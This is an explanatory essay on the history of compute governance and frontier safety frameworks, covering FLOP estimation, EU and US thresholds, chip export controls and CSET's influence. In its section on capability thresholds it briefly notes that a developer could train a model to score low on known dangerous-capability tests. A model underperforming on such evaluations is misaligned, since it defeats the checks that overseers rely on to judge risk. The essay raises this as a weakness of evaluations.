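# How AI strategy research became policy: compute governance and scaling policies, 2018 to 2026

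## The two policy ideas and how research influence can be tested

Compute governance and frontier safety frameworks are two approaches to limiting the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Compute governance uses control over the computing hardware that AI needs, or information about it, to pursue policy goals. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that sets out dangerous capabilities its models might acquire and the risk assessments and safeguards required for each. Both have roots in AI strategy research, the study of which actions by governments, developers and others would make the arrival of very capable AI go better or worse. Much of that work came from researchers, funders and organisations concerned mainly with catastrophic risk from AI, often called the safety community. This community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the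 most effective ways to do good with money and careers.

By 2026, versions of both ideas were in force. The United States controls exports of AI chips to China. The European Union places extra obligations on developers whose models take more than a set amount of computation to train. Several leading developers publish frameworks, and lawmakers have since written parts of them into statute. Papers that came before these rules are easy to find, but it is much harder to establish whether they caused the rules, and the answer may differ from rule to rule.

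### Compute and scaling laws

The word "compute" refers both to AI hardware and to the amount of calculation done on it. Calculation is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. Hardware speed is measured in FLOP per second. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare the amount of calculation to the distance a car has travelled, and the speed of a chip to the speed of the car. Slow chips running for a year can do as much calculation as fast chips running for a month, so a legal limit on chip speed applies to different people than a legal limit on the amount of calculation.

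A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, the developer feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens (words or parts of words), checks its predictions of the next token, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, called the loss. Researchers have found that the loss falls smoothly as compute increases, roughly following a power law. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by about the same factor, somewhat below one, provided that parameters and data grow as well. These regularities are called scaling laws, and they let a developer forecast the result of a large run from small ones. Pistillo and colleagues note that OpenAI forecast the final loss of its model GPT-4 this way.

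Most of the later disputes concern the difference between loss and capability. Models tend to become more capable with more training compute, but unevenly and with occasional leaps, and adjustments after the main training run can add capability with little extra compute. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms contribute the equivalent of a doubling of compute about every nine months, so a fixed number of FLOP can train a more capable model each year.

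Compute still drew researchers' attention, partly because its use had grown so much. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) puts the increase for leading systems at a factor of 350 million over 13 years. Hardware is also easier to detect, count and withhold than data or algorithms, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues.

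### Estimating the compute of a training run

For a standard language model, two numbers give a usable estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the total in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers often write N for the parameters, hence the nickname "6ND". The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, takes about two (a multiplication and an addition). The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about four.

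Take an invented model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 FLOP

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain this formula and an alternative based on hardware. In the alternative, the developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieve. One of the Commission's examples uses Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second. At this rate, the invented model would need about 50 million chip-hours, or 20,000 chips running for about 105 days.

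The Commission accepts an error of 30 per cent either way, so the range for the hypothetical model is 6.3 × 10^25 to 11.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The whole range is far above the EU's threshold of 10^25, but it straddles 10^26, the threshold in a 2023 US executive order.

The formula assumes a "dense" model, which uses all its parameters for every token; for models that use only some of them at a time, analysts count the active ones. It also covers only the text that passes through the model in training, whereas the EU threshold applies to cumulative compute. If a developer privately generates 100 samples of artificial training data and keeps the best ten, the European Commission expects it to count the compute behind all 100. The developer may leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller one. Two models of similar ability can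 therefore have quite different official totals.

### Three instruments that are easy to confuse

Rules on AI set thresholds for chips, training runs and models' abilities. News coverage and even policy papers can confuse these thresholds, though they apply to different people at different times.

| Instrument | Quantity | Who measures it | What follows above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip performance threshold | Speed, density or data-transfer rate of a chip | Chipmaker or exporter, sometimes with a laboratory check | Export needs a government licence |
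| Training-compute threshold | Total FLOP used to train a model | Developer | Reporting and, in the EU, duties to assess and reduce risk |
| Capability threshold | What a model can do | Developer, sometimes with outside testers | Stronger safeguards, or a halt until they exist |

Suppose the developer of the invented model is in China and wants to buy those 20,000 chips from the United States. The chip threshold applies before the developer has trained anything. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, introduced controls on advanced AI chips in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). Exporters must apply for a licence, and for years officials reviewed applications with a presumption of refusal. In January 2026 the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced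 that presumption with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 chip, its equivalents and weaker chips.

According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), this gentler treatment requires a "total processing performance" below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Total processing performance is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is about 15,800. The ceilings only affect how licence applications are reviewed, and an H200 bound for China still needs a licence. An independent laboratory in the United States must also verify the chip's performance, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License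 Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that applications to re-export the same chips to China from a third country still face presumed denial.

The EU's AI Act applies a training-compute threshold to models offered in Europe, wherever the developer's chips came from. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is a model "with systemic risk". The European Commission wants developers to estimate training compute before the main training run starts, because they allocate the hardware in advance. A developer that expects to exceed the threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission. It must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The developer may argue that its model is less capable than the compute implies, but it bears the burden of proof, and the duties apply while the Commission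 decides. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The two kinds of compute rule also count operations differently. The US chip score weights each operation by its number of bits, while the European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. If a chip runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, its US score is the same at both precisions, but training in 8-bit adds to the EU compute total twice as quickly.

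Capability thresholds are the most closely tied to the harms people fear. For example, a developer might decide that a model needs stronger protection against theft and misuse if it can give real help to someone making a biological weapon. The developer then runs dangerous-capability evaluations to check whether a model has reached that threshold. Some evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a numerical score. In others, experts probe the model for weaknesses, which is called red-teaming. A promise to apply particular safeguards if a model gets a particular result is an if-then commitment. If the developer also promises to stop training or deployment when those safeguards are missing, it is a pause commitment. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed the original form of such a policy in 2023 and called it a "responsible scaling policy". Anthropic uses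 that name for its own policy, and OpenAI and Google have adopted comparable documents.

Capabilities are more closely tied to harm than FLOP are, but they are harder to measure. Pistillo and colleagues observe that evaluations have no common standard, that outsiders struggle to verify them, and that a developer could even train a model to score low on a known test. An evaluation can show that a model has a capability but can hardly prove that it lacks one, and the result is reliable only after the developer has paid for the training. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that compute should serve as a first filter to pick out the models that deserve more expensive tests. That seems right, but a dangerous model below the compute threshold would go unexamined unless the law provided another way to reach it. In the EU, the Commission can designate such a model itself.

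### Five tests of influence

Because the policy instruments differ, credit for one does not extend to the others. Proposing a training-compute threshold, for example, does not earn a researcher credit for the chip controls. The credit that matters is counterfactual, meaning the difference that research made compared with what would have happened without it. Five questions help assess that difference.

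1. Did the proposal come first? A paper cannot have caused a rule that was already in force. Sastry and colleagues, writing in February 2024, treat the 2022 chip controls and the 2023 executive order as existing policy, so that paper can claim neither. Publication dates are a rough guide, though, since drafts and conversations travel earlier. The same paper lists work by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim among the earlier proposals for one provision of the order, on identity checks for foreign customers of cloud computing. Their paper bears a date only ten days before the order. If it had an effect, it must have had it before publication.

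2. Does the adopted text match the proposal? Odd details are worth more than general likeness. Two people who want a round number may both arrive at a power of ten on their own.

3. Did the authors take part in drafting? Researchers do move in and out of government: Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a co-author of both 2024 pieces on compute, had earlier worked on secondment in the UK Cabinet Office. A post like that gives access, but it does not show whose sentence ended up in which document. Officials also tend to recruit people who already agree with them.

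4. Do officials credit the research? Testimony from those who made the decision is valuable, but they may cite a paper to dignify a choice they had already made, or keep quiet about one whose authors have become a political liability. (Scholars of how governments use research have theories about both habits.)

5. Would rival causes have produced the same result? This question carries the most weight and is the hardest to answer. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified its 2022 chip controls by China's military modernisation, a motive that requires no theory of catastrophic AI risk.

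An invented case shows why the first two tests prove little by themselves. In March, a research institute publishes a paper proposing that every data centre drawing more than 100 megawatts should report to the energy ministry. In November, the ministry adopts that rule. The paper came before the rule, and the text matches, down to the number. But the national grid operator has used 100 megawatts as its threshold for large customers for ten years, and both the institute and the ministry took the figure from the operator's manual. The ministry had begun drafting in January after a blackout, and would have adopted the same rule without the paper.

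Suppose an observer who has not seen the ministry's files gives even odds that the paper had an influence. Suppose also that a match on 100 megawatts was 90 per cent likely if the paper had an influence, and still 80 per cent likely if it did not, because everyone uses the grid operator's figure. Seeing the match should then raise the observer's confidence that the paper had an influence from 50 to about 53 per cent.

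Suppose the paper had also proposed an exemption for data centres that heat public swimming pools, and the exemption appears in the rule. If the exemption was 60 per cent likely to appear with the paper's influence and 2 per cent likely without it, this detail alone would raise an observer's confidence that the paper had influenced the rule from 50 per cent to about 97 per cent. The institute would still have earned credit only for the exemption, because the ministry was already writing the rule in response to the blackout.

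## 2018 to 2021: the argument that AI can be governed through computing power

In 2016 the White House named more powerful computers as one of three causes of recent progress in AI, along with larger data sets and better algorithms, but said little more about them. Tim Hwang, then a research affiliate at the MIT Media Lab, observed in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2018) that most writing on AI's social effects also acknowledged the role of computing power without examining it further. He asked who designs the chips, who makes them and where, because the answers help determine who can control the technology. Sastry and colleagues, who set out this argument at much greater length six years later, credit him as one of the first to make it.

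### A lever and a measure

Hwang reasoned that governments can steer only what they can control. AI researchers publish their methods, anyone can download the software, and more people learn to use it each year, but chips come from a handful of companies with large, fixed factories. Hwang wrote that, compared with software and data, hardware is "more centralized, more able to be monitored, and less able to evade" control. He also expected compute to matter more over time, because it can partly replace data. A robot arm can practise on virtual objects in a simulation, and a game-playing program can learn from matches against itself, so a company with enough chips needs less real-world data.

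He was less sure that computing power would remain a way to govern AI. New techniques for learning from a few examples might reduce the compute that AI needs, and he suspected that worries about access to hardware would push researchers to develop them faster.

Two months later, OpenAI published data on the largest training runs since 2012 in *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a blog post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez usually cited as "AI and Compute". Between AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, training compute grew 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. From 1959 to 2012, it had doubled about every two years.

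Amodei and Hernandez wrote that "algorithmic innovation and data are difficult to track, but compute is unusually quantifiable." They were able to estimate these figures largely from published papers, which supported the case for tracking compute. For AlexNet they made two estimates, one from the hardware (two graphics chips running for five to six days at an assumed third of their peak speed) and one by counting operations (for 1.2 million images, each shown 90 times). Both came to about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, differing by less than a tenth.

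The growth rate has held up less well. A larger sample, covering 2012 to 2022, gives a doubling time of 5.7 months, or about a fourfold increase each year. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, had already pointed out that experiments growing at the earlier, faster rate would soon become unaffordable. By OpenAI's figures, the largest runs used hardware that cost a few million dollars, and the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware of all kinds. If spending rose tenfold each year, the cost of the largest cluster would go from $5 million to $1 trillion in a little over five years.

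OpenAI took the trend as a reason to prepare for much more capable systems. In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, Garfinkel replied that the same data could easily support the opposite conclusion, because if recent progress had needed that much extra compute, it might slow down once developers could no longer pay for the next increase. This dispute matters less for governance than it seems to, because on either reading the leading systems are expensive, so only a few organisations can build them and a regulator has few to watch.

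OpenAI did not draw that conclusion. It asked for early work on safety and misuse and, in a later addendum, for more public funding of academic research, since universities could no longer afford some experiments. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda from the summer of 2018, came closer. Allan Dafoe, who directed the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote it for people who prioritise extreme risks, "such as many in the Effective Altruism community". He listed compute among the inputs to AI progress, together with talent, data, insight and money, and cited both Hwang and the OpenAI post. Among his many other questions, he asked how a state might close off AI research "or assets (like compute)". But he did not mention hardware when he discussed how countries might verify an agreement on AI.

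### Four properties, and how the other inputs compare

Sastry and colleagues later grouped the reasons for focusing on compute under four properties of AI hardware: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated. Data, algorithms and model weights (the trained values of a model's parameters) have all four properties to a lesser degree, though the size of the gap varies widely.

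Compute has a large advantage as a target for governance because it is easy to detect, at least in big projects. The hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters needed 20,000 H100 chips for 105 days. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, so the chips alone need up to 14 megawatts, about as much as 10,000 American homes, and cooling needs more. By contrast, the finished weights would fit on a single one-terabyte drive at two bytes per parameter, the training text would fill perhaps 120 such drives, and the algorithm might fit in a ten-page paper. But outsiders can detect only the building and its power supply, and a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions with an old one.

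Chips differ in kind from algorithms on excludability, because a chip shipped to one customer is not available to another, while a thousand people can use the same algorithm at once. Model weights fall in between. A developer can keep them on its own servers and sell only the model's answers, but nobody can recall the copies after a theft or a public release. Copyright and privacy law can also put some data out of reach, as Hwang noted. Hardware is not perfectly excludable, because a customer abroad can rent a chip over the internet without importing it.

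Controlling hardware also does not give control over ideas. OpenAI's post has an appendix of important results that needed little compute, including the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. By OpenAI's estimates, training the paper's model took about 900 times less compute than training an earlier neural translation system. A rule aimed at large clusters would not have prevented the transformer's invention and could only have affected who was able to scale it up.

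Quantifiability is a weaker argument for governing AI through compute than it first appears. Data can be counted in tokens and models in parameters, although these counts reveal little about quality. Only algorithms have no natural unit. Sastry and colleagues claim that compute "can be easily measured, reported, and verified", but these three tasks are not equally difficult. Amodei and Hernandez could measure AlexNet's training compute because its developers had published the details and had no reason to lie, and even then they claimed accuracy only within a factor of two or three. Verifying a figure from a developer who wants to hide a training run is much harder.

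*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report by Miles Brundage of OpenAI and several dozen co-authors, examines how developers could prove what they say about their work. It notes that developers had no standard way to report compute, and that totals are hard to compare when chips switch between 8-bit and 32-bit numbers during a run. The report calls for at least one laboratory to account in great detail for all the compute behind a single project. An auditor could then compare the compute a company owns with the compute it reports, and ask how it used the rest. The report also calls for security features built into AI chips. With remote attestation, for example, a chip uses a secret key stored in protected memory to sign a statement about the software it is running, so that someone elsewhere can check it. Combined with other features, this might one day guarantee that a model never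 leaves a particular chip.

(They were candid about the foundations. A footnote says that experts disagree on how much large amounts of compute matter to AI progress, a question that returned when legislators began to use compute as a proxy for capability.)

### From chip design to lithography

Compute differs from data and algorithms most clearly in how concentrated its supply is. Useful text is all over the internet, and thousands of researchers can improve an algorithm, but an advanced AI chip is made in a sequence of stages, and at several of them only one or two companies do the most advanced work.

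The first stage is design. Nvidia designs its chips in California, and other companies manufacture them. In late 2017, according to Hwang, Nvidia had 72.8 per cent of the market for graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, and its Californian rival AMD had the rest. Both rely on specialised design software, mostly from three suppliers.

The designer then sends the finished design to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. TSMC of Taiwan had 59 per cent of the foundry market in 2016, and the next largest, GlobalFoundries, had 11 per cent. A single advanced plant can cost up to $20 billion. Hwang pointed out that American companies made half of the world's semiconductor sales, but about three quarters of advanced manufacturing capacity was in South Korea, Taiwan, Japan and China.

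A foundry builds chips in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, machines deposit a thin film of material and cover it with a light-sensitive coating. A lithography machine projects the pattern of the circuit onto the coating, and other machines etch away the unprotected material. This cycle repeats dozens of times. Finally, other plants cut up the wafer, then package and test the chips.

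Lithography is the tightest bottleneck in the chip supply chain. Shorter wavelengths of light can print finer patterns. ASML of the Netherlands and Nikon and Canon of Japan make the older machines, which use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Only ASML makes the newest machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light at 13.5 nanometres. These took decades to develop and use mirrors and lasers from specialist suppliers that have few competitors.

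Because the stages come one after another, a country that lacks any one of them cannot produce the chip. Money does not quickly fix this, since a new entrant has to match machines that its competitors have refined over many generations and are still improving. Hwang reports that China accounted for 57 per cent of the world's chip consumption in 2014 but had only about 6 per cent of the most advanced factories a year later. Its government had announced a plan worth $100 billion to $150 billion to catch up. A blockade is politically vulnerable because the United States is home to leading makers of deposition and etching machines but not of lithography machines, so it needs the Netherlands and Japan to cooperate.

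### CSET turns the supply chain into a policy

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, worked out what a government might do with this chain. Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence community's research agency, founded it in January 2019 with $55 million over five years from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and is the largest funder of work on catastrophic risk from AI. It also funded the Oxford research, and Dafoe thanked it in the *GovAI Annual Report 2018*, along with the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute.

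The people overlapped too. Matheny had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. In his agenda, Dafoe thanked Helen Toner, Carrick Flynn and Remco Zwetsloot, who all later joined CSET. He also thanked Amodei and Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky. These ties explain how an idea from a small research community could reach Washington quickly. They aren't evidence that the funder chose the conclusions, and CSET employed many people from intelligence and defence who had their own reasons to worry about China.

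Saif Khan wrote most of CSET's work on chips. In *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* (April 2020), he and Alexander Mann argued that specialised, up-to-date chips do AI calculations so much more cheaply than older or general-purpose ones that a developer without them cannot keep up. The same month, Khan and Flynn published *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, which proposed that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan jointly refuse to sell China the machines for advanced chip factories. China would then have to keep buying its best chips from abroad, and the countries that sold them could still refuse particular buyers, such as the military. In January 2021, Khan, Mann and Dahlia Peterson went through the supply chain segment by segment and put the American share of its total value at 39 per cent, that of allies and partners at 53 per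 cent and China's at 6 per cent. Khan's companion paper, published the same month, recommended joint controls on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines and on the most advanced of the older kind.

Much of this built on existing policy. The Commerce Department already required licences to export computers above a certain processor performance to some countries, as Hwang had described in 2018. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped sales of advanced processors to Chinese supercomputing sites, and over the next few years it and the Trump administration blocked several Chinese purchases of chip companies. By 2019 American officials had also persuaded the Dutch government to hold back ASML's licence to ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. The chip performance threshold and the first move on lithography therefore did not originate with CSET. CSET identified which machines mattered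 and which allies made them, and gave an AI-related reason for restricting exports. Khan and Matheny later took posts in the Biden administration, which issued the controls of October 2022.

### One lever, several purposes

The early authors agreed that compute was a good point of control, but wanted to control it for different purposes. Brundage and his co-authors wanted claims that outsiders could check, which might eventually support agreements between rival companies or states. Dafoe also saw verification as a condition of such agreements, and wrote that in the longer term, protection against extreme risks might require centralised control of AI development, or close surveillance of projects "with ready ability to shut them down". Khan and Flynn wanted democracies to keep their advantage over China. OpenAI's request for academic funding was meant to spread compute more widely.

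Several of these authors held more than one view at once. Khan and Flynn also helped write *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which appeared in the same month as their paper on China.

These purposes lead to different decisions about who should get chips. Suppose a Chinese company and a Californian company each want 20,000. Someone who mainly wants a verified agreement has reason to sell to both, provided the chips carry measuring devices that both governments trust, because a refusal would encourage China to build its own supply chain, which foreign inspectors could not reach. Someone who wants to slow dangerous development everywhere would limit both orders. Someone mainly concerned with keeping democracies ahead would refuse the Chinese order and help the Californian company get its chips sooner. Giving chips to a hundred universities would widen access but add a hundred places to inspect.

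Export controls widen the gap between two countries without requiring anything of the developers in front. A larger lead could make those developers more cautious, because they would have time to stop and test, but not if they use the lead to go faster. Dafoe raised the idea that races are more dangerous when the leader's margin is small, but he left it as a question. He also cited an economic model in which competition is most intense when the racers are far apart.

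Export controls were also much closer to ready than verification. In 2020 the Commerce Department already had licensing officers, lists of controlled goods and decades of practice in refusing exports, so the US government could start denying chips or machines to China at once, but nobody had a tamper-proof way to measure a rival's training run. Five years later, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) still listed open questions about how chips could report the compute used in training or the location of a cluster. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), an inspector would need hardware and software that neither side had compromised, and would have to measure chips often enough, or at random, so that nobody could slow them down just before a check. Even to estimate compute from electricity use, the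 inspector would have to subtract the power drawn by cooling and other equipment, and each subtraction would add error.

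## 2021 to 2022: US controls on AI chips for China

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule restricting China's access to advanced AI chips, the machines that make them and parts for building such machines. Earlier US controls had mostly targeted particular companies and laboratories, but the new chip limits applied to every buyer in China.

### What the rule covered

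A chip needed a licence for China if its total processing performance (speed times bits per operation) was at least 4,800 and it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions together.

The data limit reflects how developers train large models, which do not fit on one chip. Thousands of chips each do part of the work and keep exchanging results. A games console chip may calculate very fast, but it works alone. According to *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, a 2022 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, the White House wanted to restrict only the chips that developers link together in data centres.

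The rule's "foreign direct product" provisions also required a US licence for chips made abroad if their makers used certain American technology, software or equipment. CSIS pointed out that every advanced chip factory depends on American equipment. A Chinese company therefore could not design a chip above the limits and have TSMC make it without a licence.

A separate provision applied when an exporter knew that chips or parts were going into a supercomputer in China. The bureau defined a supercomputer as a system that can do 100 million billion 64-bit operations per second within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,200 cubic metres). About 5,100 of Nvidia's A100 chips would be enough.

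For chipmaking, the limits depended on what a factory produced. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists three kinds of product that brought a factory in China under the controls:

- processors and other logic chips of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or better, with three-dimensional transistors
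- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometres or less
- flash storage chips with 128 layers or more.

Suppliers needed a licence to sell such a factory any item under US export jurisdiction. By default, the bureau refused applications if the factory's owner was Chinese, and it decided case by case if the owner was a multinational. American citizens and companies needed a licence even to service foreign machines there. Another licence requirement covered parts that Chinese companies might use to build their own chipmaking machines.

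China could already exceed these limits. SMIC, its leading chipmaker, reached mass production at 14 nanometres in 2022, eight years after Intel. CSIS described the earlier American policy as keeping China about two generations behind, and concluded that the Biden administration was now trying to push China below its existing level.

The limits on chips would have made little sense without the limits on chipmaking machines. Nvidia had disclosed at the start of September that it needed new licences to sell its best chips to China. Critics objected that this would help China in the long run, because Chinese chip designers had struggled against customers' preference for Nvidia, and those customers would now have to buy from them. CSIS accepted this reasoning but thought the rest of the rule would prevent this, because the Chinese designers would have nowhere to get their best chips made.

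The bureau justified the controls by writing that China was using advanced computing to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, to speed up military planning, and to run autonomous systems for radar, jamming and intelligence. It also cited surveillance and human rights abuses. China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to make civilian technology available to the armed forces, made it hard to tell which exports would end up in weapons. These reasons concerned what the Chinese state would do with AI that worked as intended, rather than accidents or AI systems that their developers cannot control.

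### The A100, the A800 and a new measure

Nvidia's A100 shows how the limits worked. NVIDIA (2020) gives its peak speed as 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is:

312 × 16 = 4,992

At 8 bits the A100 does 624 trillion operations per second, which again gives a score of 4,992. The chip can double these speeds by skipping zeros in the data, but the bureau doesn't count that increase. It exchanges data at 600 gigabytes per second.

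The A100 was therefore 4 per cent above the limit on the score and exactly at the limit on data transfer. This close match suggests that officials started from the A100's data sheet and set the limits to catch it. If so, the limits are poor evidence of any researcher's influence.

In August 2022, Nvidia disclosed that about $400 million in quarterly sales was at stake, according to Fortune (2023). By early November it was producing a replacement for the Chinese market, the A800. The A800 kept the A100's arithmetic speed and its score of 4,992, but exchanged data more slowly, at 400 gigabytes per second, as Euronews (2022) reported from a distributor's specifications. The rule restricted chips that reached both limits, so the A800 fell outside it. The rule also covered chips that a user could reprogram to go faster, but Nvidia's spokesperson said the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the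 limit.

Cutting a chip's data transfer rate by a third reduces its usefulness by much less than a third. Suppose, with invented figures, that in each training step a chip calculates for 0.8 seconds and then exchanges 120 gigabytes of data. The exchange takes 0.2 seconds on an A100 and 0.3 seconds on an A800, so the whole step takes 1.0 seconds on the A100 and 1.1 on the A800. A Chinese developer can make up the difference by buying about 10 per cent more chips. Engineers can also shrink the gap by having chips calculate and exchange data at the same time.

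The bureau closed this gap in October 2023. It dropped the data-transfer limit, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to require a licence, and the A800 now needed one. It also introduced "performance density", the score divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A chip with a score as low as 1,600 now came under the main control if its density was at least 5.92. The A100 measures 826 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 6.04, again just above the threshold.

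Density matters because a manufacturer could otherwise sell smaller chips and let the buyer use more of them. The last row of the table shows a hypothetical chip with half the area and half the speed of an A100.

| Chip | Score | Data transfer (GB per second) | Density | Licence for China, 2022 rule | Licence for China, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.04 | Yes | Yes |
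| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.04 | No | Yes |
| Half-size A100 (invented) | 2,496 | 600 | 6.04 | No | Yes |

*Where the Chips Fall*, a later CSIS guide to the controls by Barath Harithas and Andreas Schumacher, argues that the 2022 rule was weak because officials underestimated how far a developer could get with many weaker chips and put too much weight on data transfer, which Nvidia could easily adjust. The 2023 revision also extended the licence requirement to about 40 more countries and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated, to stop Chinese buyers from ordering through subsidiaries abroad.

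Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip around a limit to enable AI work in China, "I'm going to control it the very next day." The government had previously taken about a year to control redesigned chips.

### The people who made the rule

Two institutions outside the executive branch had prepared much of the case for the controls: CSET, a Georgetown think tank, and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Congress had set up the commission to study how AI could strengthen national security, and its 750-page report in 2021 recommended export controls on China. The two institutions were connected through Jason Matheny, who sat on the commission while he directed CSET.

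*Walling Off China* (The Wire China, 2025) draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. It reports that Matheny, Saif Khan, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra of CSET had joined the Biden administration by 2021, along with Chris McGuire, who had led research at the commission. They worked at the National Security Council and the White House science office. Before the inauguration, the incoming administration had told them to start work on controls for chipmaking machines. With the backing of Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, they extended the plan to AI chips and to foreign factories that used American technology.

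Several former officials named Chhabra as a key architect of the controls because he got the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State to cooperate. A former Commerce official said Chhabra had known from his first day what he wanted, and that the White House team took existing law and "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go."

The plan was well advanced before the crises of 2022. Two people told The Wire China that Sullivan, at a Christmas party in 2021, asked why the United States would not do to Russia what it was planning to do to China. Biden approved the controls in early 2022, but talks with the Netherlands and Japan were slow. Nvidia was about to start full production of the H100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. In August, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China fired missiles into the surrounding waters. A former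 official said this made the work more urgent but denied that the controls were a response to it. The same month, the administration told Nvidia that it needed licences for the A100 and H100. It published the rule in October without waiting for the Netherlands and Japan, which agreed in January 2023 to follow.

Commerce, the department that includes the Bureau of Industry and Security, was less supportive of the widest version of the controls. The clearest evidence comes from the 2023 revision. Four former officials recalled months of argument about the new limit, and one person said that Commerce under Raimondo wanted to let Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800. The other three departments and the White House overruled it. Raimondo did support extending the controls to more countries. There is less evidence about the original rule, but Alan Estevez, who ran the bureau, publicly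 defended the decision to go ahead without the allies.

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) added details from official records. Matheny, who held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022, hired Buchanan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a law that lets the government borrow staff from universities and other institutions. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university each month. The newspaper also reported that Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021.

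The records confirm that Matheny brought a CSET colleague into the White House to work on AI policy. They do not reveal who wrote any part of the chip rule, or that a funder asked for it. Buchanan replied that he had followed all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff." The article's suggestion that the staff pursued policies which Anthropic favoured also has a problem with dates, because its example is a letter that Anthropic wrote in 2025, more than two years after the rule. (These links later became a political charge in their own right.)

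### How much depended on CSET

The case that people from CSET were decisive is strong on four of the five tests of influence. Their proposals came first, and the administration spent 2022 trying to arrange a joint refusal to sell China chipmaking machines, as Khan and Carrick Flynn had suggested in 2020. Khan and his former colleagues then took part in making the policy, which is much better evidence of influence than a similarity between their proposals and its text. Gregory Allen of CSIS called CSET and the commission "the two most influential" institutions outside government on the subject. Allen did not work for either, though as a Washington think-tank researcher he has some interest in think tanks being seen as influential.

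The administration issued the rule nearly two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few politicians thought of AI as a technology that depended on huge clusters of chips. Someone who wanted only to hurt Chinese industry would have had little reason then to single out chips for training large models, let alone to measure how fast they exchange data. Designing the rule this way required people who had thought about compute for years and could explain it to the president's staff.

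The 2022 rule follows Khan and Flynn's 2020 paper less closely on chips than on chipmaking machines. Khan and Flynn had wanted China to keep buying its best chips abroad, but the rule denied China both the chips and the machines. CSET researchers may well have changed their minds, and The Wire China reports that they wrote in favour of controlling both.

The history of the 2022 rule gives some support to the view that controls would have come anyway. In 2015 the bureau put four Chinese supercomputing organisations on its Entity List, which names foreign bodies that need a licence to receive American goods. It added five developers of very large computers in 2019 and seven more organisations in April 2021. The 2022 rule tightened the controls on 28 listed organisations, including these.

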